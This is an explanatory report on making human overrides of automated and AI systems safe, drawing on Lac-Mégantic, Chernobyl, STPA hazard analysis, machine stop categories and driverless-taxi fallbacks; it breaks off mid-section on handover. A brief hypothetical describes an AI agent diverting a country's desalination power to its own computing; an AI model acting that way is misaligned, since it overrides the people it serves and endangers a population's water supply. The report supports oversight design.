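# Designing Human Override of Automated and AI Systems So That Overriding Is Safe

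## What a human override is, and how it can cause an accident

A human override is any act by which a person stops an automated system, takes control from it or replaces one of its decisions. People override a system when they press the red button at the foot of an escalator, disconnect an autopilot, pause a drug pump or cut off an AI agent in the middle of a task. Lawmakers have long wanted such controls. In 1893, the United States Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The European Union's AI Act now requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar.

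An override is useful because automation sometimes fails in ways that its designers did not foresee but a person on the spot may notice. But an override also intervenes in a running process, which can itself cause harm. The halted process may have needed active control to stay safe, or the person who takes over may not be ready. Stopping a program halfway can leave things worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Investigators in Canada reconstructed one such train accident almost minute by minute, because an onboard recorder had logged the air pressure in the brakes after everyone had left.

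### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway freight train stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. It had five locomotives and 72 tank cars holding about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The locomotive engineer was running it alone. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes what happened next.

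That sequence depended on how the train's brakes work. The automatic brakes act on every car and slow the train in normal running. The independent brakes act only on the locomotives and are mainly for parking. The independent brakes hold by air pressure, which leaks, so a compressor on a running locomotive has to keep topping it up. Hand brakes need no air, but someone has to walk along the train and tighten a wheel on each car.

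The engineer applied the independent brakes, tightened seven hand brakes (on the five locomotives, a special-purpose caboose and the first car behind them) and shut down four of the five locomotives. He then released the automatic brakes and tested whether the hand brakes would hold the train. The rules require a crew to release all the air brakes before this test, but he left the independent brakes on, and these could hold the train without any hand brakes.

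The lead locomotive was to run through the night to keep the train's air brakes pressurized. Its engine had surged all the way from Farnham, and now it was giving off heavy smoke and spitting oil. The engineer told a traffic controller in Bangor, Maine, and the two agreed to deal with the problem in the morning. He took a taxi to his hotel. At 23:40 somebody called 911 to report a fire on the train.

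The firefighters used the locomotive's emergency fuel cut-off. The engine stopped at 23:58, and the fire went out for lack of fuel. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab to remove a possible source of ignition. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. The railway had sent a track foreman who had no background in running locomotives, and nobody started another engine. The traffic controller at Farnham knew that no locomotive was running. He had secured trains at Nantes himself, and he assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes to hold the train without one. The firefighters and the foreman left.

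Seven minutes after the shutdown, the pressure in the pipe that runs the length of the train began to fall by about 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute. After fifteen minutes, the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders was falling too. At 00:58, an hour after the engine stopped, the train began to roll. It was travelling at 65 mph when it reached the curve near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 01:15. Sixty-three tank cars derailed there, spilling about six million litres of oil. Fires and explosions destroyed 40 buildings, and 47 people died.

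The Board calculated that holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600, a third of that. Only six of the seven were effective, because a worn valve had disabled the one on the second locomotive. The independent brakes supplied another 215,500, bringing the total to 264,100, or 1.8 times what the train needed. By the time the cylinder pressure had dropped from about 70 psi to 27, the independent brakes were supplying only 97,400. Together with the hand brakes, that made 146,000, slightly less than the train needed.

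From its tests, the Board estimated that holding the train without any air in the locomotives' brakes would have taken 15 to 20 hand brakes, given the way the engineer had stopped it, and 18 to 26 under less favourable conditions. The railway's own chart set a minimum of nine for a train of this length, which would also have been too few.

It would be wrong to blame the firefighters for the accident. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists eighteen causes and contributing factors, including a cheap engine repair that did not last, poor training at the railway and weak supervision by the regulator. Only one of the eighteen mentions the shutdown, and the fault it identifies is that nobody started another locomotive afterwards. The findings also state that the fire department had to shut down the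 engine because engine oil was feeding the fire.

Three automatic protections could still have saved the train. The lead locomotive had a vigilance device, which on most locomotives applies the brakes when it loses power. On this one the device was wired directly to the battery, so when the firefighters opened the breakers, it kept its power and did not apply the brakes. Five of the eight locomotives that the Board tested behaved the same way, and there was no standard for installing the device. Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled the feature. The automatic brakes come on when pressure in the brake pipe drops by at least about 3 psi a minute, but the leak was too slow to trigger them.

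The train already had too few hand brakes set, and the shutdown exposed this. Crews had parked trains at Nantes before with too few set, and with the independent brakes on during the test. Nothing had gone wrong because a locomotive had always been running, and its compressor made up for the missing hand brakes. Nobody at the scene knew that only the burning engine was keeping the train from rolling down the hill.

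### Stops, takeovers, overrulings and bypasses

The firefighters' override was a stop, which ends or suspends the system's activity. In a takeover, a person starts doing what the system was doing, as when a driver takes over steering from a lane-keeping system. Overruling replaces one decision while the system keeps running. For example, a loan officer may approve an application that the scoring software has rejected. A bypass switches off a protective function so that operation can continue. If a machine has a switch that halts it whenever its guard is open, a technician can bypass the switch by taping it down.

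Designers of AI systems classify human control somewhat differently. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes software for governing AI agents that act in the physical world, lists five modes of human authority: a person has to approve every action, has to approve only the high-risk ones, can pause or stop the agent at any time, can take direct control, or can only inspect what the agent did. Refusing an approval counts as overruling, but inspection overrides nothing because the action is already over. The list omits bypass, which matters as much as the others for accidents because the system carries on as before with one protection fewer.

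The kinds of override also overlap. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, observe that shutting an AI system down can mean having to pass critical tasks, such as driving, to another system built to reduce the risk. If a person only switches off the software driving a car at speed, the car keeps moving with nothing steering it. Many stops are safe only if someone or something else takes over the task, and if the designer has not provided for that handover, whoever presses the button is unlikely to think of it in time.

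### What a safe state is

Much automation, such as a music recommender, can be stopped at any moment without harm. Automation is consequential when its errors or its absence can injure people or cause losses that are hard to reverse. People tend to forget the harm from its absence when they decide to shut it off. Perez imagines an AI agent in charge of a country's energy supply that diverts power from the desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent does not restore the water right away, because the plants take days to recover, and a population that drinks desalinated water has no other supply in the meantime. The scenario has some basis in fact. Perez notes that in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

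Anyone who stops a consequential system therefore needs a safe state to put it in. A safe state is a condition in which the system and what it controls pose an acceptable risk for a stated length of time. IEC 61511-1, the standard for safety systems in process plants, defines it as the "State of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted by Schneider Electric. That definition is nearly circular, but it refers to the process rather than the machine, and the difference had fatal consequences at Nantes. After the shutdown, the lead locomotive was in fine condition from a firefighter's point of view, with the flames out, the fuel cut and the power off, but the danger was in the 72 tank cars behind it.

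How long a safe state lasts matters just as much. The Board later let the air leak out of the accident locomotives and found that the brake cylinder pressure took 1 hour 6 minutes to fall to 27 psi, the pressure at which the train had begun to roll. On a similar train assembled for the test, the same fall took 1 hour 35 minutes. The Board called the time that independent brakes take to leak off "highly variable". The parked train was therefore in a safe state for about an hour, and nobody at the scene had an estimate of how long that state would last.

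Some of the locomotives rolled away again that night after seeming safely stopped. The locomotives had stayed on the rails when the tank cars derailed, then broken into two groups and run on through the town until a rising slope stopped them. The leading group stood there for about an hour and a half. Then, as its wheels and brake shoes cooled and the hand brakes lost some of their grip, it rolled backwards towards the burning town centre and hit the other group at about 8 mph.

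This problem can be more violent in chemical plants. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt may release them suddenly, as a runaway reaction or a cloud of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. American law allows for this. Even when a federal court orders work to stop because of an imminent danger, operators must be able to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and first slowing the machine under control.

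Older machinery standards describe safe states in detail, but the corresponding work for AI has barely started. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a paper on the automation of buildings, power and transport, reviews the public rules, including the AI Act's requirement that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a stop in a safe state. It finds that none of them fully specifies what a validated safe state would be in a given domain.

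Engineers sort systems by how they are allowed to fail. A fail-safe system can simply stop, like a lift whose brakes clamp when the power goes out. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, must keep working until something else takes over. Designers have to build in fail-safe behaviour. A process plant, for example, is not fail-safe on its own, but its engineers commonly arrange the shutdown valves so that losing power or a signal drives the process towards its safe state.

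The train at Nantes had elements of both fail-safe and fail-operational systems. Its automatic brakes are nearly fail-safe, because each car stores its own air and a rapid loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes. The independent brakes need pressure to hold and release as it leaks away. A train that depends on them is fail-operational, because a compressor has to keep running until enough hand brakes are on. To the people beside it that night, the train seemed safe to turn off.

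### Four ways a stop command can be unsafe

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, to catch this sort of trap in advance. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the steps. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions in the diagram. Finally, they work out how each could come about.

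An unsafe control action, in the definition of Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), is one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". The authors distinguish four ways in which this can happen, and illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation needs. The brakes stay off after landing, although the crew has armed them.
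- The controller gives the command when it causes a hazard. The brakes come on during take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order. The brakes come on too many seconds after touchdown.
- The command ends too soon or goes on too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The definition refers to "context" because the same command can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. An aircraft should brake on landing but must not brake on take-off, so nobody can say whether the command "brake" is safe without knowing which is under way. The handbook remarks that engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context.

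The same goes for "stop". Some hospital pumps deliver a drug into a patient's vein to keep up their blood pressure, and too much or too little of the drug will harm the patient. The handbook uses the fourth category only for commands that last. Pressing a stop button takes a moment, but the stop lasts until somebody lifts it, so the fourth category applies.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens with the pump's stop command | Effect on the patient |
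|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pump runs at ten times the prescribed rate and nobody stops it | Overdose |
| Given when it causes a hazard | A nurse stops a pump that is working correctly, because its alarm keeps sounding | Blood pressure falls |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A nurse stops the old pump before the replacement has begun to deliver the drug | A gap in treatment |
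| Ended too soon or applied too long | The pump restarts with the wrong rate still set, or stays off after someone has corrected the rate | A further overdose, or too little of the drug |

In the row about order, the nurse needs to take the old pump out of use and start the new one, and does both, but in the wrong order. A designer who asks only whether the stop button works will miss this case.

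The fuel cut-off at Nantes fits more than one row. Withholding the command would have left an engine on fire at the head of a train full of crude oil, but giving it cut off the air supply to the brakes. The command came out of order because nobody had first started another locomotive or set more hand brakes, and it lasted too long because no engine ran for the whole of the next hour. When a command is dangerous both to give and to withhold, it is more useful to work out what else has to happen, before it or soon after, and who will do it, than to argue about whether the person should have given it.

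The handbook also describes arrangements in which several people can each halt a process directly, without going through a chain of command. This can help where speed matters, but it also diffuses responsibility, because each person acts on assumptions about what the others are doing. The firefighters at Nantes could stop the engine, but the railway was responsible for keeping the train on the hill. The railway's man at the scene was a track foreman, and its controller, miles away, had no information showing that his assumption about the hand brakes was wrong.

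None of this is a reason to be slow to stop things in general. Failing to stop is the first entry on STPA's list, and people do it often. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach to the runway and go around, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. Perez also imagines an AI agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who can see the danger but has no account on the system and so can't act on it.

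### Five properties of an override, and what they leave out

Much of the practical advice on overrides can be summarized as five properties that an override needs so that the child, the nurse or the firefighter can act.

An override is identifiable if a person can tell which control it is and what it will act on. It is accessible if the person who needs it can reach it, has permission to use it, and can do so in time. It is observable if people can see whether it has taken effect and what state the system is now in. ISO's technical specification on the controllability of AI systems (2024) covers this under "state observability". An override is auditable if a record shows afterwards who intervened, when and why. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* logs every human intervention for this purpose. An override is tested if somebody has tried it under realistic conditions. For AI systems, the method of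 testing is itself unsettled, as the title of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests.

The fuel cut-off at Nantes does well against this list. The firefighters found it in the dark, on a locomotive that was not theirs. The railway's safety rules mention shutdown buttons at the control stand, at the control panel and at the fuelling point on either side of the locomotive, so reaching one was easy. Its effect was plain, since the engine stopped and the fire went out. The event recorder logged the shutdown to the second. The Board does not record whether anyone had tested that particular switch, but it worked at the first attempt.

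The five properties all describe the path from a person's intention to the machine's response. A control can have all five and still put the system, promptly and on the record, into a condition that kills people an hour later. Whether it does depends on things outside the control, such as the slope of the track, the number of hand brakes, or the rate of a leak. ISO (2024) puts the side effects of a change of state under a separate heading from its intended effects, which is the right place to look for this danger. But an inspector who presses the button and watches the engine stop will not see a side effect that takes an hour to appear in a part of the system the override never touched.

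Testing the end state is harder than testing the button, and it is easy to do badly. The engineer at Nantes tested whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but he left the independent brakes on. Those brakes helped hold the train during the test, and the shutdown would later remove their force. Had he released them first, the train would have moved and he would have tightened more hand brakes. The Board timed the shutdown of four locomotives and the setting of hand brakes on a similar train. The work took 9 minutes 20 seconds with seven hand brakes and 17 minutes 20 seconds with eighteen.

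## Bringing a machine to a safe state

Before anyone can stop a machine safely, its designers have to decide what condition it should end up in and what it should do on the way there. A lift can reach the ground floor by being lowered or by falling, but a fall can injure its passengers. At Nantes, the train reached its end state without incident, but that state was unsafe because the train began to roll an hour later.

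### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists them:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
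- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

A robot arm that moves sideways at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.5 seconds to stop (its speed divided by its deceleration, 2 ÷ 4). It travels 0.5 metres in that time (the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, 4 ÷ 8). At double the speed, it needs twice the time (1 second) but four times the distance (2 metres). Any delay before braking starts adds to both the time and the distance. At the original speed, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres.

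These figures assume that the motors do the braking, as in categories 1 and 2. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power, and the arm slows only as fast as friction or a mechanical brake allows. If friction alone slowed it at 1 metre per second squared, it would take 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users of the company's motor drives to keep everyone out of the machine's working area while it coasts to a stop.

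Strong mechanical brakes shorten the stopping distance but can take a robot arm off its programmed path, so it could hit somebody it would otherwise have missed. ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, from a robot manual, explains that the arm may leave its path in a category 0 stop because each joint may brake as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path.

Category 1 relies on the controller to brake the machine, which is a weakness because the controller may be the part that has failed. Schneider Electric cautions that the controlled braking is not "safety-relevant", so a designer can't count on it alone. One answer is a timer that cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped. The industrial robot controller in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* removes power after about one second. The arm in the example needs half that time to stop. With a load so heavy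 that it could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would still be moving at 1 metre per second when the power was cut.

The choice is harder when the arm holds up a load. If its vertical axis has no brake, cutting the power drops the load. With little friction, the load falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second and reaches almost 5 metres per second, much faster than the arm ever moved. Engineers therefore fit a spring-loaded brake that electricity holds open, so it closes when the power fails. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to close, the load still drops 5 centimetres. A category 1 stop can avoid even this drop, because the controller can close the brake while the motor still carries the weight.

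A category 2 stop would hold the load with the motor alone. But *Stop Category*, a page by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping a machine in case of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. While the motors have power, a fault or a stray command can set them moving again. A vertical axis without a brake therefore has no acceptable emergency stop, because both permitted categories end with the power off, which lets the load fall.

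Some machines need more than one kind of stop. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority halted escalators in ordinary circumstances with a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. At a typical escalator speed of half a metre per second, a stop spread over that distance takes about six seconds. The emergency stop acts immediately and can throw riders off their feet. That risk is justified when someone's clothing is caught in the steps, but not when the escalator only needs maintenance.

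### Shutting down a process plant in order

Stopping the machinery in a chemical plant does not stop the reactions. For example, two substances may react in a vessel and give off heat. Pumps feed them in, a stirrer mixes them, and coolant flowing round the vessel carries the heat away. Cutting the power to all of this at once stops the feed, but it also stops the stirrer and the coolant while the substances already in the vessel keep reacting and giving off heat.

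As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. Suppose the mixture normally runs 20°C hotter than the coolant, and that it warms by 30°C before anybody restores the cooling. It now gives off eight times as much heat. The temperature difference that drives the cooling has grown from 20°C to 50°C, so the coolant carries away only two and a half times as much. The mixture therefore keeps getting hotter and reacting faster, which chemists call a runaway reaction. Overpressure can arise more simply, when someone closes an outlet valve while a pump or heater is still running upstream.

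Operators of such a vessel would stop the feed first and keep the stirrer and coolant going until the reaction has died down. Next they would relieve the pressure, and only then switch off the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Some equipment has to keep running for the plant to stop safely, so the cooling may need its own power supply.

Perez describes several layers of protection in a plant, so bringing it to a safe state doesn't depend entirely on operators' memory. The first layer is an operator's response to an alarm. The next is the safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. When a measured condition such as pressure crosses a set threshold, the logic unit moves the valves and brings the plant to its defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if this system also fails.

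The automatic system acts only when a measurement crosses its threshold. Until then, the plant relies on people to interpret the signs correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began to sound early one morning in November 2014. The operators attributed the pressure to condensate collecting in the vent pipes, a common problem there. It actually came from liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

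Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally tripped the controllers into their failed state, which shut the plant down. The shutdown happened because the plant had a fail-safe design, which Perez notes is common practice but not a requirement of the standard.

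Shutting down a machine in the wrong sequence is dangerous, so the law restricts who can do it. American federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Other employees who see a hazard have a right only to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. It requires refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This division is sensible because noticing a problem takes much less training than shutting down a refinery.

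Officials' powers to stop a plant also vary. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to order it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court is impracticable. The European Union's Seveso Directive requires member states to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. In each case, the plant's own operators still have to carry out the shutdown in the right sequence.

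### How Chernobyl's emergency shutdown added power

On 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor's power surged. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, following Soviet experts, at first blamed the operators almost entirely. Their revised account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, puts much more weight on the design of the reactor, including its shutdown rods.

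A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction: atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core should reduce reactivity. In the RBMK, Chernobyl's type of reactor, the cooling water also absorbed neutrons, and it absorbed more than graphite did.

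Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was raised, the graphite kept water from filling the space the absorber had left, which gave the rod's movement a larger effect on reactivity. With a rod fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, which had been absorbing some neutrons, before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. For a moment, the shutdown therefore increased reactivity. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this effect a "positive scram".

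The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in because they had to push through water in narrow channels. If a rod moved at a steady speed, it would have spent roughly the first three seconds pushing out that bottom stretch of water.

How much this mattered depended on the reactor's state, which was exceptionally bad that night. The staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it spun down. During preparations, the reactor's heat output fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw almost all the rods to get back to 200 megawatts. The procedures required a margin equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, but a calculation after the accident gave a margin of 8. The IAEA's advisers think the operator probably did not know the margin, because the computer that calculated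 it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each result. By then, the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently, so absorbing neutrons at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom.

The test began at 01:23:04, and the operator pressed the button at 01:23:40. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, could not establish why the operator pressed it and found that nothing in the readings up to then had required intervention. By 01:23:43 the power had passed 530 megawatts and the alarms for a rapid power increase had come on. The heat turned more of the water to steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's cover, jamming the rods about halfway down.

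The commission concluded that pressing the button had set off the accident. The IAEA's advisers were more cautious. They thought that the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity as well, and called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". They also argued that it doesn't matter much whether this was the final step, since the defect existed and could have caused the accident. That seems right for anyone designing a stop. Engineers had known about the defect since late 1983, when they measured its effect during the start-up of this reactor and of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants that he would restrict how many rods they could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed the restriction. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

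The commission suspected that using the emergency shutdown at any time from about 00:30, almost an hour before the accident, would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, the operators had no safe emergency shutdown for almost an hour, and they had no indication of this in the control room.

The designers had also chosen the reactor's usual end state to suit the electricity grid rather than nuclear safety. In their documents, they rejected a fast, complete shutdown for most faults because the plants supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids. The system would instead lower the power in a controlled way and keep the plant running at a reduced level. It would drop all the rods only if the plant lost its power supply entirely. The grid was a legitimate concern, since blackouts harm people. But the commission objected that the designers had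 judged an emergency protection system by how well it served the grid, when its job was to protect the reactor.

### Where a car can safely stop

An automated car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. But a stationary car is itself a danger in a motorway lane with traffic behind it, on a level crossing, or across the exit of a fire station. Railways faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez found in a London archive, required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver chooses where to stop.

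A better stopping place usually takes longer to reach, and the car needs more working equipment to get there. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in its lane in 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, using little more than its brakes. To reach the shoulder, it also has to steer, detect what is beside it and find a gap, perhaps just after losing the sensor it would have used to find that gap.

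In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a crash when it should have stayed stopped. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of the traffic. The taxi dragged the pedestrian, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis later that month. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind.

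The taxi was already in a better state, stopped where it was, than it would have been after pulling over. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had not determined whether anybody was. It is still a reasonable response to many collisions, because a car that always stayed put would sometimes cause a second crash.

Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about 130,000 customers and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and some also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the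 service.

Waiting at a junction for an answer from a person is cautious for a single automated car, and it delays other drivers by a minute or so. It works much less well for a whole fleet in a blackout, because every car needs the same few people at once and the waiting cars may block streets that ambulances need. A designer who checks the fallback one car at a time will not find this problem.

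The Cruise and Waymo cases were both automatic fallbacks that no human commanded. They are still relevant to human override because a passenger who presses a button to end the trip, or an operator who sends a stop command from a control room, also leaves the car's software to decide where and how to stop. The person decides that the car should stop but may have very little influence over the state it ends up in.

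International rules for these manoeuvres are being introduced. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, show that the product poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. A notice issued on 30 July gives the member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

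The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is slightly weaker than "minimal risk condition". They distinguish systems that may ask a person to take over from systems that never do. With the first kind, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the person is unavailable or does not respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

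The rules specify when a car must bring itself to a safe state, but not how it should do so or where it should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The possible outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These outcomes are very different on a busy road at night. The expert group also had an explanation of how the fallback would differ between the two kinds of system, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a recommendation to drop it until the next phase of work because the group had not fully explored the differences.

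The reporting rules also have a gap. Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the vehicle engineers' association, points out that this does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define, or one that gets into a conflict on the way, as in the Cruise pull-over. On this item alone, a car that parks on a level crossing counts as a success. Other provisions may catch some of these cases. The draft has a separate clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which would seem to fit the Waymo stalls, but GlobalAutoRegs shows the experts still rewording the guidance on it in May 2026. A better rule would require a report whenever a car stops somewhere that a competent driver would have avoided, since designers could learn the most from those cases.

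### Choosing an end state

Designers can choose among at least five end states. The table ranks them by how much the system keeps doing, from most to least, and compares them on three questions.

| End state | How long does it stay safe? | What does it depend on? | Whom does it endanger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits: a car drives on at low speed | As long as the limits suit the situation | Working sensors, a sound controller and well-chosen limits | Anyone nearby, if the controller is itself at fault |
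| Hold: a motor keeps a load in place, a drone hovers | Until the power runs out | Power and a working controller | People underneath, or waiting behind |
| Retreat: a car makes for the shoulder, an aircraft lands | Usually a long time, once it has arrived | Steering, a clear route and somewhere to go | People along the route |
| Stop: a car brakes in its lane, a plant winds down with its cooling on | Until traffic arrives or the cooling fails | Brakes, or the right sequence and the equipment that supports it | People coming up behind, and those who need the service |
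| Remove power: a robot's motors go dead | Indefinitely if brakes or springs hold it, otherwise moments | Very little in the machine, a great deal in its surroundings | People below it or downhill from it |

Further down the table, safety depends less on the machine working properly and more on where it is, so the order is not a ranking from safest to most dangerous. If the controller may be faulty, the first three states are suspect, because the controller has to carry them out. If the controller is working but the surroundings are dangerous, as on a motorway, cutting the power is usually the worst choice. If someone's arm is caught in the machine, nobody should work through the states in order.

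Letting a system continue within limits is easy to overlook, because people tend to think of an override as all or nothing. When the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall two million cars in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and got a software update that added warnings and restrictions. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, compares ways of setting such limits. Where engineers fully understand the dynamics, they can prove a limit safe. For example, a self-driving car can choose its own manoeuvres as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop in time, however hard that car brakes. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, which caps how far prices may move, doesn't require such understanding but gives a much weaker guarantee. Manheim proposes an approach in between, where automated monitoring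 detects unusual behaviour and people adjust the limits at their own pace. This is attractive for systems that act faster than people can follow, but it will help only if the monitoring detects a problem before it causes damage.

The first question in the table also shows when a system needs a second end state. A drone that hovers until its battery is flat will fall, so it has to land while it still has enough charge. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 allowed for this by letting aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing, even though it took effect immediately.

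Whether a machine can be stopped safely can change while it is running. At Chernobyl, withdrawing the control rods made a working shutdown dangerous. One remedy is to keep the machine out of any state in which stopping it is unsafe. After the accident, Soviet engineers reset the switches that limited how far the rods could rise, so that the rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This reduced the depth of water beneath the graphite attached to the rods from 1.25 metres to about 5 centimetres.

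## Handing control to a person

A system that can't safely stop, or can't stop yet, needs someone or something to take over its work. Often this is a person who was doing something else a moment before. For example, an automated car nearing its motorway exit may need a driver who has spent the last hour watching a film to take over.

### The six stages of a takeover

A takeover has six stages, and it can fail at any of them.

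| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A signal reaches the person | The only signal is a light on the dashboard, and the driver is looking at a phone |
| Attention | The person drops the other task and looks in the right place | A nurse hears the alarm but assumes it is another false one |
| Understanding | The person works out what the system was doing and what is about to happen | A pilot thinks the aircraft is too fast when it is too slow |
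| Transfer of authority | The controls start obeying the person and stop obeying the system | Both act on the controls at once, or neither does |
| First action | The person moves a control, and the machine responds | The control is too stiff to move |
| Stable control | The person keeps the process within safe limits | The driver overcorrects and the car weaves across the lane |

The stages can come in a different order. An autopilot that disconnects on its own transfers authority first, so the pilots have to work out what is happening while already flying the aircraft. When people take over on their own initiative, there may be no alert, so they have to notice the problem themselves.

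Designers have the most influence over the transfer of authority, because it happens inside the machine. Control engineers have long known how to make the transfer smooth.

### Removing the jump at switchover

Suppose a controller keeps a tank of liquid at a set temperature by adjusting a steam valve, which is currently 60% open. The operator's manual dial is still set to 20% from last week. When the operator switches to manual, the valve immediately moves from 60% to 20% open. The tank starts to cool, although the operator has not touched the dial.

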